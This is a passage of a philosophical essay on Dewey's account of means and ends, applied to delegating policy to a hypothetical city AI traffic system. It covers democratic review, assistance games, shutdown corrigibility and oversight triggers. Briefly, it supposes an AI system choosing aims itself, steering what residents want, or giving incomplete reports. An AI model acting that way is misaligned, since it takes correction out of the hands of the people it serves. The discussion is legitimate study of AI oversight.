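If the vagueness claim is right, a delegate given a vague aim in advance can't confine itself to means, whether or not anyone learns anything or changes their mind. But this can be addressed without reopening the whole aim. The delegate could ask before settling a doubtful point, or the citizens could specify more at the start, though they will miss distinctions that nobody thinks of until they look at actual schemes. Some aims, such as 2 per cent inflation, are already definite enough to need little further clarification.

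### How the suit buyer sets his weights

A man who needs a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style, but those priorities could mislead him if he wants the suit for interviews for a job he hopes will pay much better than his present one. He may give style more weight than price because he has to make a good impression. If he expects to wear the suit only until he gets the job, durability hardly matters. Or he may expect to care more about style once he can afford it, and so spend more now on a suit he will still like later.

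For Dewey, the man has to judge how much cheapness should count here, given these suits and this use for them. One might object that he just adds up considerations whose weights he brought with him. Dewey replied that if he already had the weights, he would have little to deliberate about. A man who had decided that cheapness was what mattered would take the cheapest suit. Weights from earlier choices are still some guide, but a poorer one when circumstances are changing quickly.

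The reply is too quick. A man with settled weights might still have a hard decision, because there may be hundreds of suits and he may not know how long the cloth will last. He may also still want a good job and some money left over as much as he did before, with style counting for more than usual because it will help him get the job. If so, a delegate who knew about the interviews could have worked out the new weights for him.

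Dewey's case is stronger when people want the competing things for their own sake. If a resident has to choose between a quiet street and an extra half-hour with her children, there may be no deeper aim from which anyone could work out how much of one she should give up for the other. She might have to decide by considering this particular street and this particular half-hour. The suit example makes that plausible but can't establish it, because the man wants a suit mostly for what it will do for him.

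### Pursuing an end changes what a person values

The change claim is that a person's values change as she pursues an end. Dewey held that appraisal feeds back into prizing. After thinking about his interviews, the man may like stylish suits more than he did, including ones he will never wear to an interview. Acting has a similar effect, because it strengthens some habits and weakens others, and these habits make up a person's character. So by the time a person judges the result, she may not have quite the same values as when she set the aim.

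This claim would most weaken the case for setting aims in advance, because a forecast based on a person's old values may not serve her once those values change, as with the resident who misses her old street. A very good forecaster might also predict the change in her values. The council would then know that in five years residents will care more about the old street than they do now, but it would still have to decide whether to follow their present or future preferences.

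The claim also needs more support than the other two. People's values must change in this way often enough to matter, which is a question of fact, and their later values must deserve more weight than their earlier ones. Dewey saw that later values don't always deserve more weight. Arguing against hedonists, who measure good by pleasure, he pointed out that someone who persists in an act that troubles her may stop feeling the pangs of sympathy and then have more pleasure on balance. Likewise, a resident may get used to heavy traffic and forget that she ever enjoyed sitting outside, but it would be odd to say that she has learned what quiet was worth.

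As a safeguard, Dewey holds that people can appraise their new likings too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that before endorsing a desire we should ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of someone who had it. This check is sensible, but it means that a person who has lived with a result doesn't automatically have the last word on it. Her neighbours might reasonably think her earlier judgment was better.

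### Whether appraisal needs a final end

The standard objection to Dewey is that his theory covers only the value of means. The walker can judge the log only if she wants something it can help her reach. If she wants to reach the lake only to swim, and to swim only for her health, we can then ask why she wants health. It seems the chain must either stop at something good in itself or go on forever. A critic could allow it to stop at whatever a person happens to want, but then Dewey would offer no more than the familiar view that desire supplies ends and reason finds the means to them.

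Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop somewhere, because judgment eventually runs up against what he called "the brute act of holding something dear". When the walker decides about the log, she doesn't ask whether she ought to mind a serious injury. She could ask that on another day, perhaps if someone were drowning in the lake, but then she would take something else for granted, such as her concern for the person in the water. She takes some prizings for granted in each decision, but none is permanently exempt from question.

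This is enough to stop the regress, since a decision today requires only that something is beyond question today. It also partly answers the critic who thinks reason serves whatever a person happens to want. When the walker criticises one desire she relies on others, as that critic would expect, but over time the whole set can change. Dewey hasn't shown that she would eventually give up every desire. Her wish to avoid pointless pain might survive every examination. He needs only the weaker claim that a desire that has survived past examinations is still open to future ones.

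The cost claim would hold even if Dewey's reply failed, because people with a final end still have to weigh what they would give up to reach it. The vagueness claim would hold too, because happiness, the most popular candidate for a final end, is one of the vaguest. The change claim would be harder to defend. If a known final end settled how much everything else is worth, any change in the walker's values would be either a correction or a mistake, and somebody who understood the end well enough could tell her which before she lived through it.

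The reply also supports part of the opposing view. If people must always hold some ends steady to judge anything, a council isn't irrational to hold an aim steady while a delegate works toward it. Dewey objects to arrangements in which nobody can ever revisit the aim.

### Nissen's criticisms

In *John Dewey on Means and Ends* (1977), Bruce Nissen argues that Dewey's criticism of the usual distinction between means and ends fails, as does the continuity he put in its place. Nissen argues, among other things, that Dewey never invalidated the distinction between instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value, which it has in itself. Dewey did show that one thing can have both. In *Educational Values*, another chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he says that arithmetic as well as poetry should at some time be enjoyed for its own sake, and that a pupil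 who never enjoys it this way will get less use out of it. But Nissen seems to be right, because showing that a thing has both kinds of value doesn't show that there is only one kind.

None of the three claims requires abandoning the distinction between ends and means. The cost claim uses it, since the walker weighs the lake's attractions against the drawbacks of a log that she doesn't want for itself. The change claim can use it too, because people's values can change when they come to love something they took up only as a means.

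Nissen also argues that the relation between means and ends isn't symmetrical, and that we don't always prize the means as much as the end. The ditch example supports him. The walker loses all interest in the log if she hears that the lake has dried up, whereas a broken log makes the lake harder to reach but no less pleasant. This asymmetry is a serious problem for Dewey's statement in *Human Nature and Conduct* that means and ends are "two ways of regarding the same actuality", but not for the cost claim, which requires only that what she learns about the log should affect whether she goes. The other two claims are also unaffected, since learning about means can lead people to make an end more definite, or to care about it less, even if they never valued the means as much as the end.

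A more damaging criticism concerns external means, which don't become part of the end they serve. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation*, a stick of wood may be useful for making a violin, and the violin for making music, and enjoying the music can be part of a good evening. The saw that cut the wood is not part of the evening. Choosing different means changes the end when the means are part of it, as the music is. But many means are like the saw, and a concertgoer has no reason to care which saw the violin maker used.

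The cost claim still holds, because external means have costs too. The vagueness claim now holds only where different means would lead to results that people could tell apart and care about. If two ways of programming the traffic lights produce identical traffic, choosing between them decides nothing about the aim. The change claim also becomes narrower. External means can still change people who handle them or live near them, as years of guard duty might change a guard who never cared for the work. But when a delegate handles the means and residents see only the result, this source of change largely disappears for the residents.

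Nissen also accuses Dewey of confusing an end with the plan for achieving it. When the walker works out that she should lay the log across the narrowest part of the ditch, she completes her plan, but her end may have been clear all along. If she would count reaching the lake by another route as success, only her plan was unfinished. The simple version of the ditch story therefore doesn't support the vagueness claim. The claim survives in Richardson's form because a specification changes what counts as success. For example, a council that wants children to play outside won't be satisfied with low injury figures if the streets are empty.

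His last criticism is that Dewey comes close to a utopian belief that means necessarily resemble their ends. This is false as a general rule, since an injection is nothing like good health. Political cases can make the belief tempting. A government that uses terror to build a free society trains police who are good at terror and citizens who are used to fear, and both are still there when the government says it has finished. This is likely to go wrong because terror has lasting effects on the people involved, not because means must resemble their ends. Whether other means have lasting effects has to be found out case by case.

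## The pragmatist argument applied to democratic government

The walker who turned back at the ditch had chosen both the aim, reaching the lake, and the means, crossing on the log, and she would have been the one hurt if she fell. She had every reason to take what she learned about the crossing seriously, and she was the one who could give up the walk. A government splits these roles. In the commuting case, the council sets the aim, the AI system chooses the means, and the people on the newly busy street live with the traffic.

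An argument about one person's deliberation therefore needs two additions before it applies to a state. Someone has to tell the council how the traffic affects the street, and the council and its voters must have some reason to care. Better information doesn't give them that reason. Suppose that, on some common scale, a scheme is worth 2 to each of 900 commuters and −25 to each of 100 people on the street. The total is 1,800 − 2,500 = −700. But if everyone votes for what suits them, the scheme wins by nine to one, even if the commuters know all about the noise. A person can just stop when her losses outweigh her gains, but a public has no single set of gains and losses to weigh, and many philosophers deny that adding them up across different people is the right way to create one.

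### Publics, officials and voters

Dewey (1927) argues in *The Public and Its Problems* that political life begins when people's dealings affect others who took no part in them. A conversation between two people is private if it affects only them, but not if they are merchants planning to monopolise a market. When the effects on others are serious enough to need systematic attention, the people affected, for better or worse, make up a public. Dewey's example is the feud. An injured man used to take revenge by himself, but then his friends and relatives joined in, and the quarrel could last for generations. Eventually, people who had no part in the original injury set up ways of settling such disputes.

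A public in this sense often forms because of the means. The residents of the quiet street had no common cause until the traffic arrived. Members of a public may also have no vote on the aim, and they needn't agree with one another. *On the Legitimate Means for Political Action*, which discusses the sociologist Noortje Marres's reading of Dewey, gives the hypothetical example of petrochemical companies dumping waste in a wood. The waste harms the neighbours, the farmers who water their crops from the river, and eventually fishing communities on the other side of the world. The fishing communities may want a ban on every chemical that affects their fish, while the farmers may only want to stop the pollution that spoils their water, since their own pesticides could be getting into the river too.

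Dewey accepted officials and representation. He thought it necessary to set some people apart to protect the interests of those who suffer the side effects of dealings they weren't party to. Pedersen (2020), in *John Dewey on Public Office and Representative Democracy*, argues that the many readers who treat Dewey as a romantic about participation overlook how much he had to say about holding office, and that he judged a state partly by how well its officials look after the public interest. Dewey objected to separation, which happens when the people who choose the aims or the means lose touch with the people who live with the results. This can happen even in a town meeting, if it ignores half the town, and an official who chooses means for others can avoid it by staying in touch with them.

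Dewey also considered every voter an officer of the public, who can betray that trust, just as a senator can, by voting for his own financial gain. On this view, the 900 commuters ought to vote as people responsible for the street as well as the road. Dewey hoped that education and discussion would make people more likely to do so, but he admitted that they can rarely set their private interests aside completely in a political role. The argument from means to ends depends on this hope in politics, though it didn't in the ditch example, because the walker already cared about her own leg.

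### The shoe and the shoemaker

Dewey was replying to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that society had become too complex for most citizens to have relevant opinions about what government does. In his view, nobody is "omnicompetent", equally knowledgeable about tariffs, transport and social security. Lippmann wanted officials to make policy with the help of experts. The public would step in only when officials couldn't settle an issue themselves, and then only to back one group of leaders against another.

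Dewey answered that the man who wears the shoe "knows best that it pinches" and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. This is a weak argument against Christiano's division of labour, because it leaves the remedy to the shoemaker. But it shows why timing matters, since the wearer discovers the pinch by walking, after the shoemaker has done his work. A customer who had to describe the perfect fit beforehand, and could never return to the shop, would probably end up with shoes that didn't fit.

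The comparison also makes the wearer's job look easier than it often is. A pinch hurts at once and in a particular place, so the wearer knows the shoe is responsible. A resident whose local shops close one by one over five years may not connect the closures with the traffic signals. Some shoes also damage feet without hurting them, and then the shoemaker knows best. Likewise, people who live with a policy know some of its harms best but may need an expert to tell them about the others.

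Later in the same chapter, Dewey restricts experts further. He writes that their skill lies in discovering the facts on which policies depend and making them known, not in framing policies or carrying them out. This is in tension with his example of the shoemaker, who seems to choose the remedy. Perhaps Dewey meant that experts should report the facts and that officials, who answer to the public, should decide. If so, the commuting system has more authority than he would have given any expert, since it both works out the facts and picks the scheme.

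Dewey warned that experts who become a specialised class are "shut off from knowledge of the needs which they are supposed to serve". Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, reads this as a charge of self-contradiction. Experts who mean to serve people's needs but close themselves off from correction lose the knowledge they need to do so. Festenstein notes that this argument is fairly narrow because it doesn't apply to rulers who don't care about people's needs. He finds a broader argument in Dewey's remarks on privilege. Comfortable people tend to blame other people's misery on laziness or improvidence, so they may misunderstand a complaint even when it reaches them.

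Dewey's better argument is that people often don't know what they need until they have talked about it. A technocrat could respond to the warning by running good surveys, which can identify the problems residents already know about without giving them any power. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he thought people use democratic politics to work out what their interests are as well as to assert them. Residents who fill in separate forms might each report a bad night's sleep. If they met, they might realise that they also miss stopping to chat outside, which nobody had thought of as something the street provided.

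For the same reason, Dewey valued majority rule largely for the arguments before the vote, when people change their views to meet the objections of minorities. He wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses, observe the results, and revise them readily. This extends his account of a single person's end-in-view to a whole public.

He also doubted that rule by experts could last. If ordinary people were as ignorant and jealous as its advocates claimed, they would hardly submit to it quietly, and the experts would need the support of either big business or the masses. This prediction seems too sweeping. Many countries have put up with independent central banks for decades, though these have power over only a limited field.

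### Trotsky and the law of history

Dewey took up political means again in *Means and Ends* (1938), his reply to Trotsky. As the American Trotskyist George Novack (1965) recounts, Dewey had headed the commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges in the Moscow trials. Trotsky wanted to answer the essay, but other work kept him from it.

Trotsky wrote that a means is permissible if it really leads to the liberation of mankind. Dewey accepted this test, and he agreed that liberation was an end worth striving for, but he objected that Trotsky then stopped looking at consequences. Trotsky deduced from a supposed law of history that class struggle was the way to liberation, as a doctor might deduce the only route to health from one law of biology and never examine another patient. Even if the law were true, Dewey argued, it would show only that class struggle drives history, not that history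 is heading for liberation. The law also gives people no basis for choosing among the many ways to conduct a class struggle.

None of this rules out class struggle. In *Between Means and Ends*, Livingston (2017) shows that Dewey defended coercive tactics such as strikes as democratic means to democratic ends, but criticised violence for its consequences.

The essay gives only limited support to the case against fixed aims, because Dewey objected to Trotsky's dogma about means but did not dispute his aim, "the liberation of mankind". A delegate that kept checking its forecasts against results, and dropped methods that didn't work, would escape this criticism even if its aim never changed. But Trotsky's aim is so vague that holding it fixed leaves nearly everything still to decide, while holding a target for commuting times fixed settles much more. Dewey's acceptance of Trotsky's aim is therefore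 weak evidence of how he would have treated a fixed commuting target.

### Habermas, Lindblom and Richardson

In his 1960s essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways of relating experts to politics. In the decisionistic model, which he associated with the sociologist Max Weber, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. Reason can guide the choice of means, but when ultimate values conflict, somebody simply has to decide. In the technocratic model, experts have worked out so much that politicians have little left to choose, and technical requirements replace aims. In the pragmatistic model, which he connected with Dewey, experts and politicians keep questioning each other. People's needs guide what experts investigate, and learning what is possible, and what it would require giving up, can lead people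 to reinterpret their needs.

Christiano's proposal divides the work much as the decisionistic model does, though he expects citizens to reason about their values. Habermas thought that technology seems to dictate its own direction only when nobody examines the interests behind it. He held that only the pragmatistic model necessarily involves a democratic public, because experts and politicians can't reinterpret people's needs without them. But he also thought that the model's supporters underestimated how hard it is to translate between technical language and everyday life, and that mass democracies were losing the kind of public discussion the model requires.

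The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar view of ends and means by watching administrators rather than thinking about democracy. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) he describes an official who has to move tenants out of tenements before demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants somewhere decent to live, avoid trouble in the neighbourhoods that receive them, and rely on persuasion where possible. He can't say in general how much goodwill he would give up for speed. But when he compares two actual plans, he may find that the main difference is that one is a little quicker and the other causes a little less trouble. Choosing between them settles how much each value counts in this case. Lindblom concluded that administrators choose values and policies at the same time.

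If Lindblom is right, the official makes part of the choice that Christiano reserves for citizens. Lindblom wasn't much troubled by this. He counted a policy as good if the various interests could agree on it, even for different reasons, and he expected most important values to have an organised group looking out for them. Motorists, who have associations, can rely on this more than the people on one quiet street can.

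Richardson's account of specification made sense of Dewey's remarks on vague ends, and *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) applies it to government agencies. Legislatures often give agencies vague or conflicting aims and leave the agencies to specify them. For example, the US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Chemists and doctors can estimate how many people will fall ill at each level of pollution, but no estimate settles how large a margin is adequate. Richardson doesn't think agencies can avoid the problem by adding up what people would pay for each outcome, because this takes their valuations as given and leaves them no room to rethink their ends.

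He worries that agencies with this much discretion can dominate citizens, meaning that they can exercise arbitrary power over them. He proposes making the agencies' reasoning about ends part of democratic deliberation, so that the people affected can contribute to it and officials have to answer for it.

The four writers would handle the same decision differently. Suppose the city's planners find that the fastest scheme would send traffic down the quiet street. Lindblom would expect them to compare it with a slightly slower scheme and adopt whichever the organised interests will accept, so the aim might shift a little without anyone announcing it. Richardson would let the planners decide what "shorter commutes" includes, as long as they reason openly and answer to the residents and the council. Habermas would send the findings back to the politicians and the wider public, because the findings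 may change what people think they need. Dewey would also want to know whether the people on the street have recognised that they share a problem, since they can't make much use of a consultation until they do.

The four writers also disagree about the source of the problem. Lindblom traces it to a limit on what anybody can say about values in general, which would affect a benevolent dictator as much as a democracy. Richardson's argument starts from vague instructions, so it weakens as the instructions become more exact. Exact instructions wouldn't satisfy Dewey or Habermas, who think people may want something different once they understand what is possible. Lindblom therefore gives the least support to the claim that citizens should be closely involved, though his description of how means and ends mix is the most down-to-earth of the four.

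### The burden on citizens

If citizens have to keep up with the means as well as the aims, they seem to need the free time and expertise that Christiano and Lippmann said they lack. Dewey replied that most people don't need to carry out the investigations. They only need to be able to judge how the knowledge that others supply bears on common concerns. He thought critics underestimated this ability because they were judging people who had been deprived of facts and exposed to propaganda. What people can understand also depends on the tools and ideas around them. A mechanic doesn't have to be cleverer than Isaac Newton to talk about ohms and amperes, which Newton couldn't do.

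Dewey's definition of a public also limits how much each citizen has to do. Only the people whom a scheme seriously affects belong to its public, so a resident can leave the dredging of the harbour to others if it doesn't seriously affect her. But she probably belongs to dozens of other publics, including those for her water, her pension and her children's school, and she may not know that some of them exist. People with more money and free time will find it easier to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sceptics who think Dewey was extravagantly optimistic about what citizens can manage.

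The objection seems to rule out joint inquiry into everything. It is weaker against joint inquiry into a few policies whose effects people can see for themselves, so a road is a much better candidate than an interest rate. Dewey thought that democracy must begin in the neighbourhood. His modest account of what citizens have to know could also rely on Christiano's chain of analysts and journalists. They would have to report enough about side effects for citizens to judge the aims of policy as well as whether policy serves those aims. This would take more work, but may still be feasible.

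### Whether Dewey imposes one ideal of life

The American philosopher Robert Talisse thinks Dewey's democracy is unacceptable even if people have plenty of time for it. In a paper that Frega and Trifirò (2010) introduce in *Pragmatist and Democracy*, he points out that Dewey saw democracy as a way of life. It was supposed to shape the family, the school, industry and religion as well as the government, and direct them all towards human flourishing, which Dewey called growth. But, as the political philosopher John Rawls argued, free people who reason well still reach different moral and religious views. If a state may coerce people only when it can justify the coercion to each of them, it can't organise society around an ideal that some of them reasonably reject. Talisse concludes that Dewey's democracy is oppressive in Rawls's sense.

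Ralston's *In Defense of Democracy as a Way of Life* (2008) answered earlier versions of this objection. Ralston complains that Talisse judges Dewey by Rawls's standard instead of Dewey's own, but concedes that Deweyans today have to deal with pluralism somehow. His main reply is that Talisse distinguishes too sharply between theories that prescribe values and theories that prescribe procedures. On Ralston's reading, Dewey mostly offers a procedure, in which people with conflicting values jointly investigate their shared problems and work out terms for living together.

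Still, much in Dewey supports Talisse. Pedersen, who is sympathetic to Dewey, says Dewey thought a life without any public role was deprived. A cloistered nun who has vowed obedience might reasonably disagree.

A believer can accept Dewey's argument about government without sharing his ideal. She can agree that public aims have drawbacks, that the people who suffer from them are often the first to notice, and that a state should be able to change course when they do. She can still vote for the same aims all her life, and she doesn't have to treat her faith as a hypothesis.

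A citizen who thinks some public aim should never be open to revision is a harder case. He may believe, for example, that God requires the state to keep Sunday free of trade whatever the consequences. A pragmatist can agree to protect certain aims from frequent review, as governments do with low inflation, but would defend the protection by its consequences, and the citizen would say this misses the point. Talisse seems right that Deweyans can't be neutral here. Probably no one could be, because the law on Sunday trading either allows reconsideration or it doesn't.

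Talisse's own alternative also supports examining aims. He bases democracy on the earlier pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that anyone who believes something takes it to be true and so has to respond to evidence and argument. Talisse thinks people can do this properly only where they have free speech, open debate and access to the institutions that make decisions. A voter who believes that a road scheme is worth its cost would then be committed to listening to the people who live beside the road, whatever her ideal of life.

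## The middle position: delegate the means and review the aims

A pragmatist can let a delegate choose the means, as long as citizens find out how the means worked and somebody can change the aim as a result. A voter, for example, can listen to the people who live beside a road without designing it herself. Dewey accepted officials and experts, and he objected to fixed ends because nobody could revisit them. Christiano might also accept this arrangement, since citizens would have to pay close attention only when an aim came up for review.

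Elections alone are a poor way to review aims, because voters have to choose between whole packages of them. Scholars of the European Union and of climate policy have described institutions that review one aim at a time and gather the information required.

### Revising goals by comparing results

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a pattern they found in EU rule-making, in fields from drug approval to rail safety. They call it experimentalist governance, in the pragmatist sense of treating every solution as provisional. It has four steps:

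1. EU institutions and member states agree on a broad goal, such as full employment, and on how to measure progress.
2. National ministries or regulators pursue the goal however they think best.
3. In return for this freedom they report regularly, and their peers compare their results with those of countries that tried other means.
4. The people who set the goal periodically revise it, along with the measures and procedures, and bring in new participants whose views have turned out to matter.

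Ordinary delegation assumes that whoever gives the instructions knows what they want well enough to recognise disobedience. Sabel and Zeitlin think this is often false, because people learn what problem they are solving by trying to solve it. A country that departs from an EU instruction may be serving itself, but it may also find something the EU prefers to the options already considered. If the EU punished every departure, it would never learn about these better options. So the country has to explain its choices instead of proving that it followed the instruction, and its peers judge the explanation because they know enough to spot a bad one.

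The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, replaced seven detailed laws with one broad one. It required member states to bring their waters to "good status" by 2015 but left much of that term undefined. In 2001 the national officials in charge of water set up an informal forum. Its working groups developed indicators from what countries were already doing and updated their guidance as they learned. The forum reviewed its own organisation every two years.

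In Sabel and Zeitlin's account, these officials kept the goal of clean water and worked out what it meant. That fits Dewey's claim that ends are vague until people consider the means. A harder test of the system would be a case where the public gave up an end because the means were too burdensome, which didn't happen here.

Delegates may also report only what makes them look good. Sabel and Zeitlin's remedy is a "penalty default", a fallback rule so unattractive that everyone would rather cooperate than face it. In the Florence Forum, where energy ministries, regulators and companies discuss the electricity market, the European Commission has threatened to use competition law. That could leave obstructive parties worse off than a compromise would. A similar threat might work on the company that supplies a city's AI system, or on the department that runs it.

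Experimentalist governance suits cases where policymakers recognize that they don't know how to reach their goal, and where nobody can impose a solution alone. A city with one AI system doesn't fit these conditions well, because it has no second delegate for comparison. It could try different schemes in different districts or compare results with other cities, though cities that use the same system may learn less from each other.

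Most of the people doing the comparing are officials and experts. Sabel and Zeitlin hope that citizens will find it easier to challenge governments that must justify their choices publicly, but they grant that democratic results don't follow automatically. They describe how the designers intended the institutions to work, and say the evidence was too limited for an overall assessment of how well the institutions do work.

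### Mapping the pathways before choosing one

People can compare results only after somebody has built the road. In *Cartography of pathways*, Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch (2015) propose a way to examine ends and means together before acting. They start from Dewey's account of inquiry, in which people notice a problem, analyse it, identify their objectives and propose means. People then judge the means by their likely consequences, and may revise the objectives in light of those consequences. After acting, they repeat this step with the actual consequences.

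In a policy assessment on this model, researchers and the people affected first work out what the problem is, or set out rival versions if they disagree. They then map several pathways, each combining objectives and means with the likely consequences, including effects on objectives that nobody had listed. The researchers publish the map, with its uncertainties and value judgments, without recommending a pathway. After a public debate, politicians choose one. Later the researchers study what happened and use their findings to start the next assessment.

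In a hypothetical example from Edenhofer and Kowarsch, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and plans to use carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest way to do this involves a lot of bioenergy. But growing the crops changes land use, which could raise emissions again, and may make food more expensive. The government then adds food security to its objectives, may have to weigh them differently, and might even revise the 2°C limit.

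Even if bioenergy works badly, there may be another way to meet the limit, so it would be hasty to drop it for that reason alone. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that people may have to abandon an objective if even the best available means have severe side effects. By this test, one bad scheme is a reason to look for a better one, and a reason to question the aim only if the alternatives are also bad. The public can't apply the test if it hears only about the chosen scheme.

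Whoever maps the policy pathways has a lot of influence. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", and they want policymakers and other affected groups to help select the pathways. They say the UN climate panel's working group on limiting climate change already follows their model to some extent. Its 2014 report explored the implications of different levels of ambition without recommending one.

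They admit that the work is laborious and that researchers know little about the effects of past policies. An AI system might make the work much easier. A system that compares thousands of road schemes to pick one has already done much of the mapping, and somebody only has to instruct it to keep the comparisons. But a map is only a forecast. Residents can't learn from it how they will feel after five years on the new street, so the assessment has to continue after the decision.

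### AI systems that are uncertain about the aim

These institutions rely on people to notice when an aim needs revising. Some AI researchers have tried to make the system itself uncertain about what people want. According to *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that treating an AI system's objective as fully specified leads systematically to misalignment, where the system pursues something other than what people value.

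In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game, building on earlier work by Alan Fern and others. A person and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. On the standard definition, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) sets out, the system tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

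E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here t numbers the steps, and Σₜ adds up the rewards from all of them. At step t the world is in state sₜ, the person does hₜ and the system does aₜ. The reward r measures how good this is, and it depends on θ, a parameter that stands for the person's values. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less if it is below 1. E is the average over everything the system is uncertain about, including θ. For each possible θ the system has a probability b(θ), and it updates this when it sees the person do h:

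new b(θ) = b(θ) P(h | θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(h | θ′)

P(h | θ) is the probability that a person with values θ would do h, and the denominator sums over every possible θ′.

Suppose residents mind traffic noise either a little or a lot. A scheme is worth 10 if they mind it a little and −20 if they mind it a lot, and the system starts out 80 per cent confident that they mind it a little. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the system tries the scheme. The residents then complain. The probability of a complaint was 0.1 if they minded a little and 0.6 if they minded a lot, so the probability that they mind a lot rises from 0.2 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. Its expected value is now 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so the system withdraws the scheme.

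This is much better than a bare target, and it also gives the system a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a system unsure what a person wants can do better by letting that person switch it off, because the person's attempt to do so is evidence that the system was about to do something they didn't want.

But the system can learn only about values that its designers allowed for. Early experiments used about ten or fewer possible values of θ, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* used about 10⁴⁰⁰. Even so, the system can't learn that residents miss chatting outside the front door, however much they complain, if no possible θ includes it.

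### When acting changes what people want

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the usual setting as one in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. Dewey would make the more basic objection that the residents don't fully know the objective either, and that part of it may not exist yet. The model can represent how costs affect what is worth pursuing, because the reward can include them, but it is less suited to vague or changing ends. It treats a resident's complaint as evidence of a view she already holds, when she may be forming that view as she complains.

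A defender could reply that θ can describe both residents' current tastes and how those tastes would develop under each scheme. Then θ is fixed again and the system can learn about it. This is mathematically possible, but the designers still have to choose between present and later tastes, and they can't settle that by watching how residents behave.

Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, makes a similar assumption. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that researchers often treat alignment as static. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants can have this problem too, because they take their current guess about a user's preferences as the target.

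*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by letting θ differ from one round to the next. Its benchmark is about 63 per cent of what the best pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, given a standard assumption in computer science. With the paper's algorithms, the person and the system fall short of this benchmark by an average amount per round that shrinks towards zero as play continues.

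However, the whole sequence of preferences has to be settled before the first round. Residents' tastes may change with the seasons, but not because of the road. If preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an adversary can stop the pair from ever catching up with the best strategies. In a game with three possible preferences, two signals the person can send, and a score of 1 for a perfect round, the pair falls short by at least a sixth of a point per round on average.

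This is a worst case, because the adversary picks each preference to defeat the pair. Residents who come to miss their old street don't choose their preferences that way. So the result doesn't rule out systems that learn about ordinary changes of mind, but their designers would have to assume something about how people's preferences respond to what the system does.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and cite Dewey's ends-in-view. They treat people's preferences as part of the changing state of the world, so the system can alter preferences as well as traffic, and its designers have to ask which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran want changes that are coherent and well informed, that people would endorse on reflection, and that leave them free from manipulation and able to act. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes work by Klassen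 and others that judges a system by each party's satisfaction over a whole course of events, so a scheme that pleased residents for a month and then disappointed them could score badly.

These proposals are much closer to Dewey's view, but they make human review more important. Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as "a control problem over evolving human preference trajectories", and a democrat will want to know who is in control. Somebody has to judge whether residents would endorse a change in their own tastes. If the system makes that judgment, it is choosing some of the aims itself, and it may also influence what residents want.

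### A delegation with review built in

A council could use an uncertain system and still leave decisions about the aim to people. It might authorise the commuting system on these terms, with figures chosen only for illustration:

- The system may change signals, lanes and bus routes to cut the average commute by a tenth. It treats the trade-offs that residents have stated as estimates.
- Its authority expires after two years. If the council doesn't renew it, the signals go back to their old timings.
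- A review starts early if night noise on any residential street rises by more than 3 decibels, if through traffic there rises by more than a quarter, or if 200 residents ask for one for any reason. The system makes no further changes in that area until the review ends.
- Every six months the system publishes the best schemes it rejected, with the time each would have saved and its effects on each street.
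- A panel of councillors and residents, including some from the affected streets, can change the target, the trade-offs or the limits, or drop the aim altogether.

The expiry date works as a mild penalty default. A department that likes the faster roads has to argue for them, because it will lose them if it does nothing. The report of rejected schemes is a small pathway map. The panel gives a vote to people on the street, who on Dewey's account belong to the public the scheme has created.

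Suppose noise on the quiet street passes the limit after eight months. The report shows that the chosen scheme saves six minutes a day and the best rejected scheme would have saved four without sending traffic down that street. If four minutes is enough to meet the target, the panel can switch schemes and keep the aim. If it isn't, and every scheme that meets the target makes some street too noisy, the panel has good reason to ask whether the target is worth meeting. It may lower the target, or make it more definite by ruling out savings that come from moving traffic onto residential streets.

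Asker Bryld Staunæs's *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (2026) makes a similar power a condition of democracy. He holds that the people an algorithm governs must be able to interrupt and reconfigure it, and that only the need to keep the world habitable takes priority over this. The early review lets residents interrupt the commuting system, and the panel can reconfigure it. However, the arrangement depends on honest and complete reports from the system.

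### Whether the council can choose the right triggers

The limits on noise and traffic protect residents only from harms that the council thought of, and it probably didn't think of lost conversations in the street. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty for the most advanced AI systems. The planning stage determines which impacts an organisation emphasises, whom it consults and how it measures success, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A critic could add that if the council knew which harms mattered, it could have written them into the trade-offs and would not have needed the review.

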